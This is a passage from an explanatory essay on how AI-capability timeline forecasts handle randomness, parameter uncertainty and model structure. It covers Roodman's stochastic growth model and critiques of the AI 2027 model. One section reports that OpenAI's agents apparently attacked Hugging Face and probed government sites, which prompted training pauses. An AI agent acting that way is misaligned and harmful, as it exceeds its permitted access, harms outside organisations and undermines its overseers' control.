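- d*W* is the random part, a fresh draw at every step from a bell curve with mean zero and variance d*t*. Each draw is independent of all earlier ones.
- *σ* sets the strength of the noise, and the square root makes the noise grow with the economy. Roodman chose this form largely because it gives the equation an exact solution.

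By his estimates, trend growth in 10,000 BCE is about 0.016% a year, while a typical year's shock is about 0.5%. The accumulated trend takes more than a thousand years to outweigh the typical accumulated effect of the shocks, so early accidents could easily matter.

Roodman also built a version with several inputs and no randomness, which gives another reason to take small shocks seriously. He ran it twice, starting with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The economy that started with more took off around 1800, while the other fell into a permanent poverty trap. Near such a threshold, a shock of a fraction of a percent is enough to determine whether the economy takes off or stays poor.

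### Fitting the equation and simulating from it

Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the whole sequence of recorded GWP figures most probable. The equation gives a probability distribution for each observation based on the previous one and the number of years between them, so the method can handle very uneven gaps. This matters because his first two observations are 5,000 years apart and his last two are nine years apart. Because the ancient figures are more uncertain, he gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

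To check the method, he simulated histories with a known scale effect and tried to estimate that effect from them. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 on the same histories for an older method that adds a simple error term to a deterministic equation.

In one of his two kinds of simulation, he started 20 histories in 10,000 BCE with the same parameters, so only the shocks differ. One history "explodes" (GWP goes to infinity) by 3000 BCE, while others haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527. He imagines that in the history that exploded early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and the breakthroughs snowballed from there.

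In the other kind, he ran 10,000 histories and let the parameters vary too. For each history, he drew the four parameters once, from a joint bell curve based on the errors of the fit, and kept them fixed while the shocks changed at every step. The equation, the rule linking the size of the shocks to the size of the economy, and the assumption that shocks are independent were the same in every history. Roodman notes that his percentile bands therefore leave out uncertainty about the structure of the model.

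Starting from 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, and the chance of no explosion ever is about 1 in 10^69. He gives the median a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. That range reflects uncertainty in estimating the median from the data, and it would exist even if the future contained no shocks. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, his formula gives the spread due to shocks alone, which puts the middle 80% of explosion dates between about 2041 and 2056.

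In this model, noise widens the range of forecasts and also delays the median explosion by about two years, compared with setting *σ* to zero and keeping the other estimates the same. The delay arises because uneven growth compounds to less than steady growth with the same average. An economy that grows by 20% one year and shrinks by 10% the next ends up 8% larger, while steady growth of 5% a year would make it more than 10% larger.

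Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He points out that real innovations take time to spread, that energy and natural resources are limited, and that people change their behaviour as circumstances change. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse.

### Does real history look like one of the simulated ones?

Recorded GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is less impressive than it sounds, since Roodman fitted the model to the same record. He therefore ran a harder test, which works like this for the year 1820:

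1. Fit the model using only the observations up to 1700.
2. Simulate 10,000 paths from 1700 to 1820, each with its own parameters and shocks.
3. Find where the real 1820 figure, $741 billion, falls among the simulated ones.

It falls at the 95th percentile. He repeated the procedure for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and independent of each other. Instead, the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile, and those for the four dates since 1990 are all low.

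He also ran formal tests on the full fit. The results passed the test for even spread but failed the test for independence. If shocks were independent, a pattern as strong as the one he found would turn up less than 1% of the time. Three other versions of the data also failed the independence test.

| Data begin | Data after 1950 | Scale effect *B* | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
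|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |

Roodman mildly prefers the version in the top row. It leaves out the time before language, when innovation probably worked differently, and it is less sensitive to short business cycles, which can hide long-run acceleration. Still, the choice of data moves the median by up to 32 years, about twice the width of the 80% range due to shocks.

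The size of the noise is a further problem. For 2019, the fitted equation implies trend growth of about 7% a year, with a typical shock of about ten percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth from 2010 to 2019 stayed between 2.9% and 5.8%. He warns that the rigid link between the noise and the trend may have led him to misjudge how random economic history is, and the recent figures suggest it did. His model is good evidence that chance can compound over long periods, but it is a poor guide to the size of next year's shock.

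### Shocks that last

Three results in a row above the 90th percentile are what one would expect if good decades tend to follow good decades. Roodman's independent shocks can't produce such a tendency, but a modeller can add it with one more parameter. In a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), each year's shock keeps a fraction *φ* of the previous year's:

this year's shock = *φ* × last year's shock + a fresh random draw

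With *φ* = 0.5, a draw of −1 doubling reduces progress by 1 doubling in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third, for an eventual total of 2. With *φ* = 0.8, the total is 5. Over a long forecast, persistence can therefore matter more than the size of the individual shocks. When *φ* is near 1, the shocks act almost like a change in the growth rate.

Another kind of persistence comes from switching between regimes. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) describes American growth as alternating between fast periods, associated with booms and bubbles, and slow ones that include plateaus and recessions, with the long-run rate between the two. A modeller could simulate this by giving each run a fast rate and a slow rate, with some chance each year of switching between them.

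AI progress may have had a persistent shock recently. METR's time-horizon trend has been steeper since 2024, and so have the trends on other benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers behind the AI Futures Model, thinks a likely reason is that companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They can't keep scaling it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expects growth to fall back towards its long-run average. If he is right, forecasters will predict milestones too early if they treat the recent rate as permanent, and too late if they treat it as a single lucky year.

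Few recent forecasts simulate persistent shocks, and one that does is about society rather than AI capability. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) has five simulated experts agree on 15 features of a future society, each with three possible states, and on how the features influence one another. A Monte Carlo simulation then moves the society forward period by period, with each feature shifting to the state that best fits the rest. "Structural" shocks alter the table of influences, to test what happens if the experts misjudged those influences. "Dynamic" shocks, which follow an AR(1) process, disturb the features as the simulation runs and can change which state a feature takes when two fit almost equally well. A trajectory model of AI could use the same design, with parameter draws in place of the structural shocks.

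### Rare jumps

Some events are too large and too rare for a bell curve of yearly shocks to represent. A new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI) might permanently raise the growth rate. A war or an export ban could cut off the supply of chips for years. A company or a government could stop training altogether.

Kokotajlo wondered about including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend's slope. The effect of such a change would grow every year, unlike that of an ordinary shock.

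OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are examples of halts. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It gave no end date for this pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

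At 3 doublings a year, a complete two-week stop would set progress back by only about 0.12 doublings, far less than a typical shock in the yearly-shock model. A six-month stop would set it back by 1.5. These figures assume that the whole field stops, but OpenAI's competitors were free to carry on, so the effect on the world's most advanced system should be smaller. The length of a halt and the number of companies that join it therefore matter at least as much as how often halts happen.

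The two pauses also don't look independent. Both followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents did things they shouldn't have, and more capable agents may cause more such incidents. A modeller who gives every year the same chance of a pause would miss this. Making the chance rise with capability might be better, and pauses would then slow progress more as AI improves.

### A model with yearly jumps

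A few additions to the yearly-shock model are enough to include both new paradigms and halts. The growth rate starts at 3 doublings a year. Each year the modeller makes three random draws:

- *N* is 1 if a new paradigm arrives and 0 if not. The chance is 10%.
- *H* is the share of the year lost to a halt. There is a 10% chance that it is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0.
- *e* is an ordinary shock from a bell curve centred on zero.

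The update rule is then

growth rate = last year's growth rate + 1.5 × *N*

level = last year's level + growth rate × (1 − *H*) + *e*

Both probabilities and both effect sizes are invented for illustration. One possible run goes as follows.

| Year | *N* | *H* | Growth rate | *e* | Level at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +0.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.1 | 9.2 |
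| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.6 | 13.1 |

The run reaches the milestone of 12 in year four. With the same ordinary shocks but no halt and no new paradigm, the levels would have been 3.4, 6.1, 9.2 and 11.6, and the run would not have reached the milestone until year five. The halt removes 1.5 doublings once. The new paradigm offsets that loss in its first year and adds another 1.5 doublings every year after.

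After two years this run is well behind the trend, yet it finishes early. That can't happen in the draw-once model, where any run that is fast in year four was already fast in year one. An ensemble of smooth runs can match the overall probability of reaching a milestone by a given date and still mislead people about how much warning they would get.

The jumps change the average forecast as well as its spread. In this example, the chance of at least one new paradigm within four years is 34%, and each year's chance of one raises the average growth rate by 0.15 doublings a year. If the modeller estimated the 3 doublings a year from a period that included a change of paradigm, the trend already contains part of this effect, and she should lower the starting rate before adding jumps to avoid double counting.

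In the intelligence-explosion model by Li and colleagues, all progress comes in jumps. The smooth version of the model always takes about 17 months to explode, but when progress consists of a few large ideas, between 14% and 20% of simulated histories explode within a year. Li and colleagues matched the two versions on the average growth of the logarithm of capability, and a different choice would change the share of early explosions.

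Li and colleagues also prove that when the parameters are known, the uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink in relative terms as the explosion approaches. Roodman's equation behaves in nearly the same way. The middle 80% of waiting times runs from about 8,700 to 15,800 years starting from 10,000 BCE, and from about 22 to 37 years starting from 2019. The second range is hundreds of times narrower in years, but the upper end of each range is 1.7 or 1.8 times the lower end. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time of capability rather than to a calendar date.

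### Too few jumps to learn from

The main objection to putting randomness inside each run is that nobody has the data to set the numbers. This objection is weaker for ordinary year-to-year variation, which can be measured at least roughly. Roodman's estimate of *σ*, from only 35 observations, has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, though that error assumes his equation has the right form. Large jumps are harder to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that they are rare in measures of technological progress generally, and that AI systems almost never go from chance performance on a task to above 90% in one round of scaling.

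That argument is about jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, but these inputs could still change suddenly themselves. If a company halts training, capability can fall behind the calendar trend while remaining predictable from compute. The evidence for smoothness therefore counts against sudden leaps from ordinary scaling, but hardly at all against halts and supply disruptions.

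Even where the evidence applies, a short record is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a jump were 26% a year, ten years would still pass without one about 5% of the time, so forecasters who have seen no jump in ten years can't firmly rule out any lower chance. If they have seen one, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45% a year, and a modeller who picks 10% a year is mostly guessing. Over the next five years, that interval implies a chance of a jump between about 1% and 95%.

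The reply is that leaving jumps out is also a guess, because it sets their probability to zero. Zero best fits ten years without a jump, but a 5% chance per year fits nearly as well and implies a 40% chance of at least one jump in the next decade.

A modeller can treat the jump probability as an uncertain parameter, draw it once for each run, and then use it to pick the jump years at random. Its range will be a judgement, like the ranges for many parameters in draw-once models. The modeller can easily check how much the probability matters by running the ensemble with it set to zero, 5% and 20%. If the median date barely moves, the poor data have little effect on the median, though the early and late percentiles may still depend heavily on the guess.

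## The case that the choice of model matters more than either

Every run in an ensemble uses the same equations, so if those equations are wrong, more runs repeat the error, whether the random values enter once per run or at every step. Suppose each doubling of capability in the toy model really takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes four months, which matches the forecaster's rate of 3 a year, but all 12 take 29 months instead of 48. In her draw-once ensemble, only about 3 runs in 100,000 finish that early. Yearly shocks centred on zero would widen the ensemble but leave its centre near 48 months.

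A modeller can partly protect herself against choosing the wrong curve shape by putting several into the simulation and drawing one for each run, but this covers only the shapes she has thought of. The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 did this. It is a good test case because outsiders went through its code line by line and the modellers later replaced the forecast.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

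*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" in its own labs. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophes, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains, so it assigns zero probability to the halts described in the previous section.

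The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons at an 80% success rate. Lifland's main inputs were as follows.

| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Change in the length of each later doubling | 10% | none |
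| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland thought an AI might need to do very long tasks on METR's scale before it could replace engineers, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, put the required horizon at only 1.5 months.

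Each run also draws a shape for the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% longer. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, they take 72 months in total on the exponential curve, 37 on the superexponential one and 162 on the subexponential one. The model then shortens these times on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland's median for this method was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

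A rough calculation can compare the effect of the shape with that of the other inputs. It draws the first doubling time and the required horizon from Lifland's ranges and leaves out everything else, including the research speedup. The years needed to reach the required horizon are as follows.

| Shape of the curve | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in every run | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13 |
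| Superexponential in every run | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Lifland's mixture | 1.9 | 4.6 | 13 |

Switching every run from exponential to superexponential halves the median. But the spread within each row is wider than the gap between the medians, because Lifland gave the two sampled inputs such wide ranges. On these numbers, parameter uncertainty matters at least as much as the choice between the two main curves. The better evidence that structure matters comes from what the modellers fixed or left out.

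### A curve that reaches infinity

The 10% rule has a consequence that is easy to miss. If the first doubling takes time *d*, the second takes 0.9*d*, the third 0.81*d*, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

*d*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 10*d*(1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*d*, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first one. If *d* is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

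The computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. Rearranged to give the horizon *H* after *t* months, the rule is

*H* = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero, so the formula divides by zero. After that the bracket is negative, and when titotal calculated the time horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. As titotal accepts, this alone doesn't disqualify the curve, since a formula can be a good approximation over a limited range. The model also stops using the curve once a run reaches the required horizon.

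The more serious complaint is that the April model fixed the size of the cut instead of giving it a range. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, the curve reaches infinity after *d*/*α* months. A cut of 5% puts that at 90 months, 8% at 56 and 15% at 30. Someone who saw thousands of runs and an interval stretching to 2039 could easily assume that the modellers had varied everything important.

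When *d* and *α* are fixed, the infinity date also doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. The table shows how the time needed changes if only the starting horizon changes, again without the research speedup.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 32 | 12.0 years | 3.6 years |
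| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Peter Johnson, another reader who reran the code, found this behaviour in the full model and concluded that its output hardly depended on the current time horizon. This slightly overstates the case for the median, which, as Lifland pointed out, ranged from 2027 to 2035 in Johnson's own chart as the starting horizon fell. But the early part of the distribution barely moved. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, according to titotal. Superexponential runs largely determined the early dates because they made up nearly half of all runs.

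Lifland first defended the result, then agreed that it was probably wrong. He had in effect chosen the superexponential settings for a 15-minute starting horizon, and he would have given such fast growth a much lower chance if the starting horizon had been shorter. The AI Futures Project later explained more fully that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon is 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon, and its next doubling should take 4.5/0.9^36 months, or nearly 17 years. Its horizon would then not become infinite for more than 160 years.

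With this answer, the nanosecond test no longer counts against the curve. It also means that a modeller can't vary the starting horizon and the doubling time independently, although the original code did. The date when the curve reaches infinity still depends entirely on the present doubling time and the assumed cut.

### Should the trend be superexponential at all?

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting doublings to get faster. METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months over the whole period since 2019. People also seem to need less new skill to move from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects.

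titotal answers that a recent speedup is weak evidence for this particular curve. It could equally be a one-time boost or a switch to a faster exponential. The second reason may not carry over to language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. A third reason, that companies now release models sooner after training them, turned out to point the other way. If older models waited longer for release, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looks. Lifland withdrew that argument.

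On the main question, however, he decided that 45% had been too low. His strongest argument is based on the definition of a time horizon, which METR measures by how long tasks take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would succeed at the required rate however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, and needs only finite computing power, the curve must reach infinity at some finite amount of computing power, which an exponential curve never does.

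The argument is good for the far end of the curve, but it gives much less support to a 10% cut that starts at 15 minutes, since growth could stay close to exponential for years and bend upwards only near the end. Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for the formula. They implied that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no other formula that was as simple and fitted better, so he kept the same one for the next model, with a median cut of 8%.

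The past data are not enough to choose between models. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One follows the superexponential rule with a cut of 8.4%, and the other speeds up more gently and never reaches infinity. They fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

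### Errors that no draw could reveal

The model's calculation of research speedup contained a plain mistake. Lifland estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the speedup halfway between these points, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The model averages the speedup with 1 to represent the part of progress that comes from more computing power. Halfway to the milestone, each calendar month therefore counted as 2.0 months of progress when it should have counted as 1.4.

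Every run contained the mistake, so the spread of dates could not have revealed it. titotal found a sign of it by running the model backwards. The equations implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Correcting the interpolation moved the median date back by nine months.

Running a model backwards, or backcasting, is an easy test, but its results need careful interpretation. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched old time horizons much better than before, while the exponential curve matched them worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the improvement was partly luck, since nobody had tried a backcast before publication. It also gives little weight to the earliest data points, which come from a different set of very short tasks.

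titotal found a different kind of problem in the second method, "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland preferred. That method starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. It then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made feedback. By Lifland's estimates, lengthening the time horizon takes about 18 months at the 2024 pace and the other gaps about 24 more.

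Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put the first date in 2026. But the code never used the curve; it used a range of dates that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He says the fit informed his range and the table of forecasts showed the adjustment. Even so, the curve made this step look more like a measurement than it was. The group later agreed that the benchmark step served little purpose and dropped it.

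An update dated May 2025 let the 10% cut vary over a range, allowed superexponential growth to begin later in a run, and replaced the simple research speedup with a more detailed one. These changes, together with corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project, which paid each critic $500, maintains that its main conclusion still holds because 30% is a serious possibility. titotal thinks the update improved the model in some respects but sees no good reason for the delayed superexponential growth. He also thinks that extra complexity makes a model worse when there is so little data to check it against.

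### The shift of three to five years

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model shows more clearly how much a model's structure can matter. With every parameter at its median, the original time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential, or September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model predicts one in December 2031, between three and five years later. The group attributes the five-year difference from the superexponential version to four sources.

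| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Revised parameter estimates | 1 year |

The first row combines two changes. One adds diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had left out. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. The modellers hadn't noticed that their equations assumed this. The other change lowers the estimate of how much AI helps in the years before it can replace coders. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the interpolation mistake.

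The third row answers one of Johnson's complaints. He had objected that nothing in the old model limited research when computing power was scarce.

About 0.6 years of the shift, within the last row, comes from time horizons at the 80% level growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. That is the part most directly due to new measurements. Roughly three of the five years come from changes in how the model represents research, including a corrected bug. The group itself says that better modelling changed its view more than new data did. (The four changes interact, so applying them in another order would probably divide the five years somewhat differently.)

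Under the new model, there is only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old method's median date. The old ensemble's range holds up better, since December 2031 lies well inside Lifland's original interval of 2025 to 2039. His very wide range for the required horizon happened to leave room for mistakes elsewhere in the model. A forecaster can't count on this, because the next structural error could push dates beyond the interval.

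The same people, working from largely the same evidence, moved their central date by several years within nine months once they thought harder about the equations, though this doesn't show that the new equations are right.

### Averaging several models

The most systematic remedy is to run several models and combine their results. If model *i* gives a probability *P*ᵢ(*t*) that the milestone arrives by time *t*, and the forecaster gives that model a weight *w*ᵢ, the combined probability is

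*P*(*t*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*t*) + …

with weights that add up to 1. In a simulation, each run first picks a model at random according to the weights and then draws that model's parameters. The mixture of growth curves in the April model was a small version of this.

Choosing the weights is difficult. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster starts with a weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability that model assigns to the past data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works well when some models fit the past data better than others. But the two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well would keep nearly the same weights they started with, so the combined forecast for 2030 would depend on a judgement the forecaster made before looking at the data.

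titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them. The table shows when each reaches the two time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential with research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
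| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

With equal weights, half of the curves reach the 10-year horizon by the middle of 2029. If the forecaster drops the two fastest curves as implausible, that date moves to the middle of 2031. Choosing which curves to include is already a form of weighting, because a modeller who includes three variants of a favourite idea gives it three times the weight of an idea with one curve.

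Averaging models also can't add an idea that they all lack. Such shared gaps are more likely because AI forecasting models tend to derive from the same earlier models. For instance, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model inspired many of the choices in the AI Futures Project's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models would be.

### A simpler model as a check

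A forecaster can also compare an elaborate model with a deliberately simple one. If they give similar dates, the added complexity probably isn't responsible for the forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster can examine what the elaborate model adds. Daniel Kokotajlo did this by switching off superexponential growth in the December model and keeping his other parameters the same. The date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, it moved back to 2030. Most of the difference therefore came from how he read the same short trend.

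Kwa's 2032 date for 99% automation of AI research comes from a model that doesn't use time horizons. It is broadly compatible with the bigger model's median of late 2030 for the automation of coding, which should come earlier. But the two models aren't fully independent. Both assume that AI speeds up AI research while improvements get harder to find, so an error in that assumption would affect both.

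The AI Futures Project has also tried a calculation that leaves out research feedback. It took the revenue of frontier AI companies as roughly $20 billion in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, revenue reaches $100 trillion, comparable to the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation is a useful cross-check because it uses different data and ignores benchmarks. But it is very crude, because every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to the automation of coding. It is somewhat reassuring that three methods point to the early 2030s, but each assumes that a steep recent trend will continue.

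### Widening by judgement

The last remedy is to accept that the model is incomplete and adjust its output by hand. In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. He added years to account for factors outside the models and mistakes he hadn't found. The later corrections also moved the models' forecasts to later dates, which he takes as a sign that his instinct to adjust was sound.

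He also adjusted the December 2025 model's forecast, moving the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were again unknown mistakes and the possibility that companies will run short of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He adjusted less for mistakes than in April because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

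Kokotajlo added about a year to his medians and widened his distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, would still not exist in 2050. His gut feeling favoured earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly went with the model. The other forecaster instead used judgement to correct the model.

For the period after coding is automated, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Allowing for factors outside a model can therefore make a forecast earlier as well as later.

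Adjustments like these are better than presenting the raw ensemble as the forecaster's full view. But nobody can rerun them, and one success is little evidence that they are reliable. When a forecaster manually moves the 90th percentile by 23 years, the late end of the published distribution is mostly a personal judgement, however many runs produced the original figure.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the field's methods as immature. Language models drafted most of the review, with people directing and checking the text. Few forecasts have come due, so there is little to calibrate against, and influential models have had little independent validation. The researchers want funders to pay for adversarial testing of core assumptions and regular comparisons of predictions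 with outcomes, by institutions independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. The history of the April 2025 model supports this recommendation. Because its code was public, two outside readers were able to find problems within a few months that its makers had missed.

The review also discusses the choice of what to forecast, which comes before any equation. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap reflects the difference between having a capability and deploying it, but Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years, a larger shift than any single correction to the AI 2027 model produces.

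### Is a flawed model worse than none?

titotal doesn't object to toy models as an exercise. The objection is to people making life decisions on the strength of them. In physics, a model normally earns that kind of trust through a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data, and the AI 2027 model had neither. Charts, code and thousands of simulations can persuade a casual reader that the result follows from evidence when much of it follows from guesses. An exact-looking distribution may then leave people more confident than they were before, and less prepared for a future that none of the runs contained. On this view it is wiser to admit ignorance and choose plans that hold up across very different futures.

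One episode gives this some support. The *AI 2027* website carried a chart of time horizons that many readers took for the model's forecast, and members of the team shared it as new results came in. The chart actually showed a separate illustrative curve, which had its own coding error. The team apologised, though it argues that a typical path from the real model would have made the new results look even more favourable to short timelines.

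Another critic suspected that the modellers had tuned the many free parameters until the output matched what they already believed. Lifland tried to avoid this but concedes that he probably did it to some extent, and that having so many adjustable inputs is a reason for distrust. But the modelling also changed Kokotajlo's beliefs, and was a large part of why he moved his median later, to 2028.

The group's best reply is that people have to act on some view of the future whether or not they write it down. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Someone who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in effect assuming that it will change little for a long time, while someone who avoids all long commitments is in effect assuming that it will change a lot soon. Choosing a robust plan also requires a view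 of the future, since the person has to decide which futures the plan should work in. A plan based on AGI being equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years would be very different from one that gives some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies.

An explicit model also lets other people find its errors. Lifland's intuition may well have contained errors similar to a wrong interpolation or a missing term for diminishing returns, but nobody could have found them there. This is the stronger half of the reply, and the events of 2025 support it. It justifies publishing a flawed model with its code, but not treating the first version's median as a planning date. The modellers say they never asked anyone to trust the model completely.

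Some of the disagreement is about how precise the published answer should be. One critic accepted that forecasters should use probabilities but doubted that intuition could justify a single median for an event with so few precedents. If a modeller has no reason to prefer 40 to 50 as the central value of an input, this critic would run the model with both and report the whole range of medians. For the April 2025 model, that would have meant running the ensemble separately for each growth curve and for several sizes of cut, then publishing the medians side by side. The result would be harder to quote than a single year, but readers would see how much the date depended on the curve.

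## How much of the spread comes from parameters and how much from noise

Once a forecaster has chosen her equations, she can calculate how much of the spread in her forecast comes from uncertain parameters and how much from noise. For the toy model, a short formula gives the split, which depends mainly on how far ahead she forecasts compared with how much history she has.

Suppose one model combines the two toy procedures, so that the growth rate has a standard deviation of *s* and each yearly shock has a standard deviation of *σ*. After *T* years, the level is the growth rate times *T*, plus the sum of the *T* shocks.

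The calculation is easiest with variances (squared standard deviations), because the variances of independent quantities add up. Each shock has a variance of *σ*², so *T* of them contribute *σ*²*T*. An error in the growth rate recurs every year, so after *T* years it has grown *T* times as large and its variance *T*² times as large. Therefore

variance after *T* years = *σ*²*T* + *s*²*T*²

With the earlier values of 1 for *σ* and 0.5 for *s*, the standard deviations, in doublings, are as follows.

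| Years ahead | Shocks alone | Growth rate alone | Both | Parameter share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 71% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 83% |

Standard deviations don't add, so the smaller source widens a forecast less than its size suggests. Leaving every shock out of the ten-year forecast would reduce its standard deviation only from 5.9 doublings to 5.0. Leaving them out of the one-year forecast would cut its standard deviation by more than half. A draw-once ensemble is therefore far too narrow at short range, even if it is nearly wide enough at long range.

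### Past noise becomes parameter uncertainty

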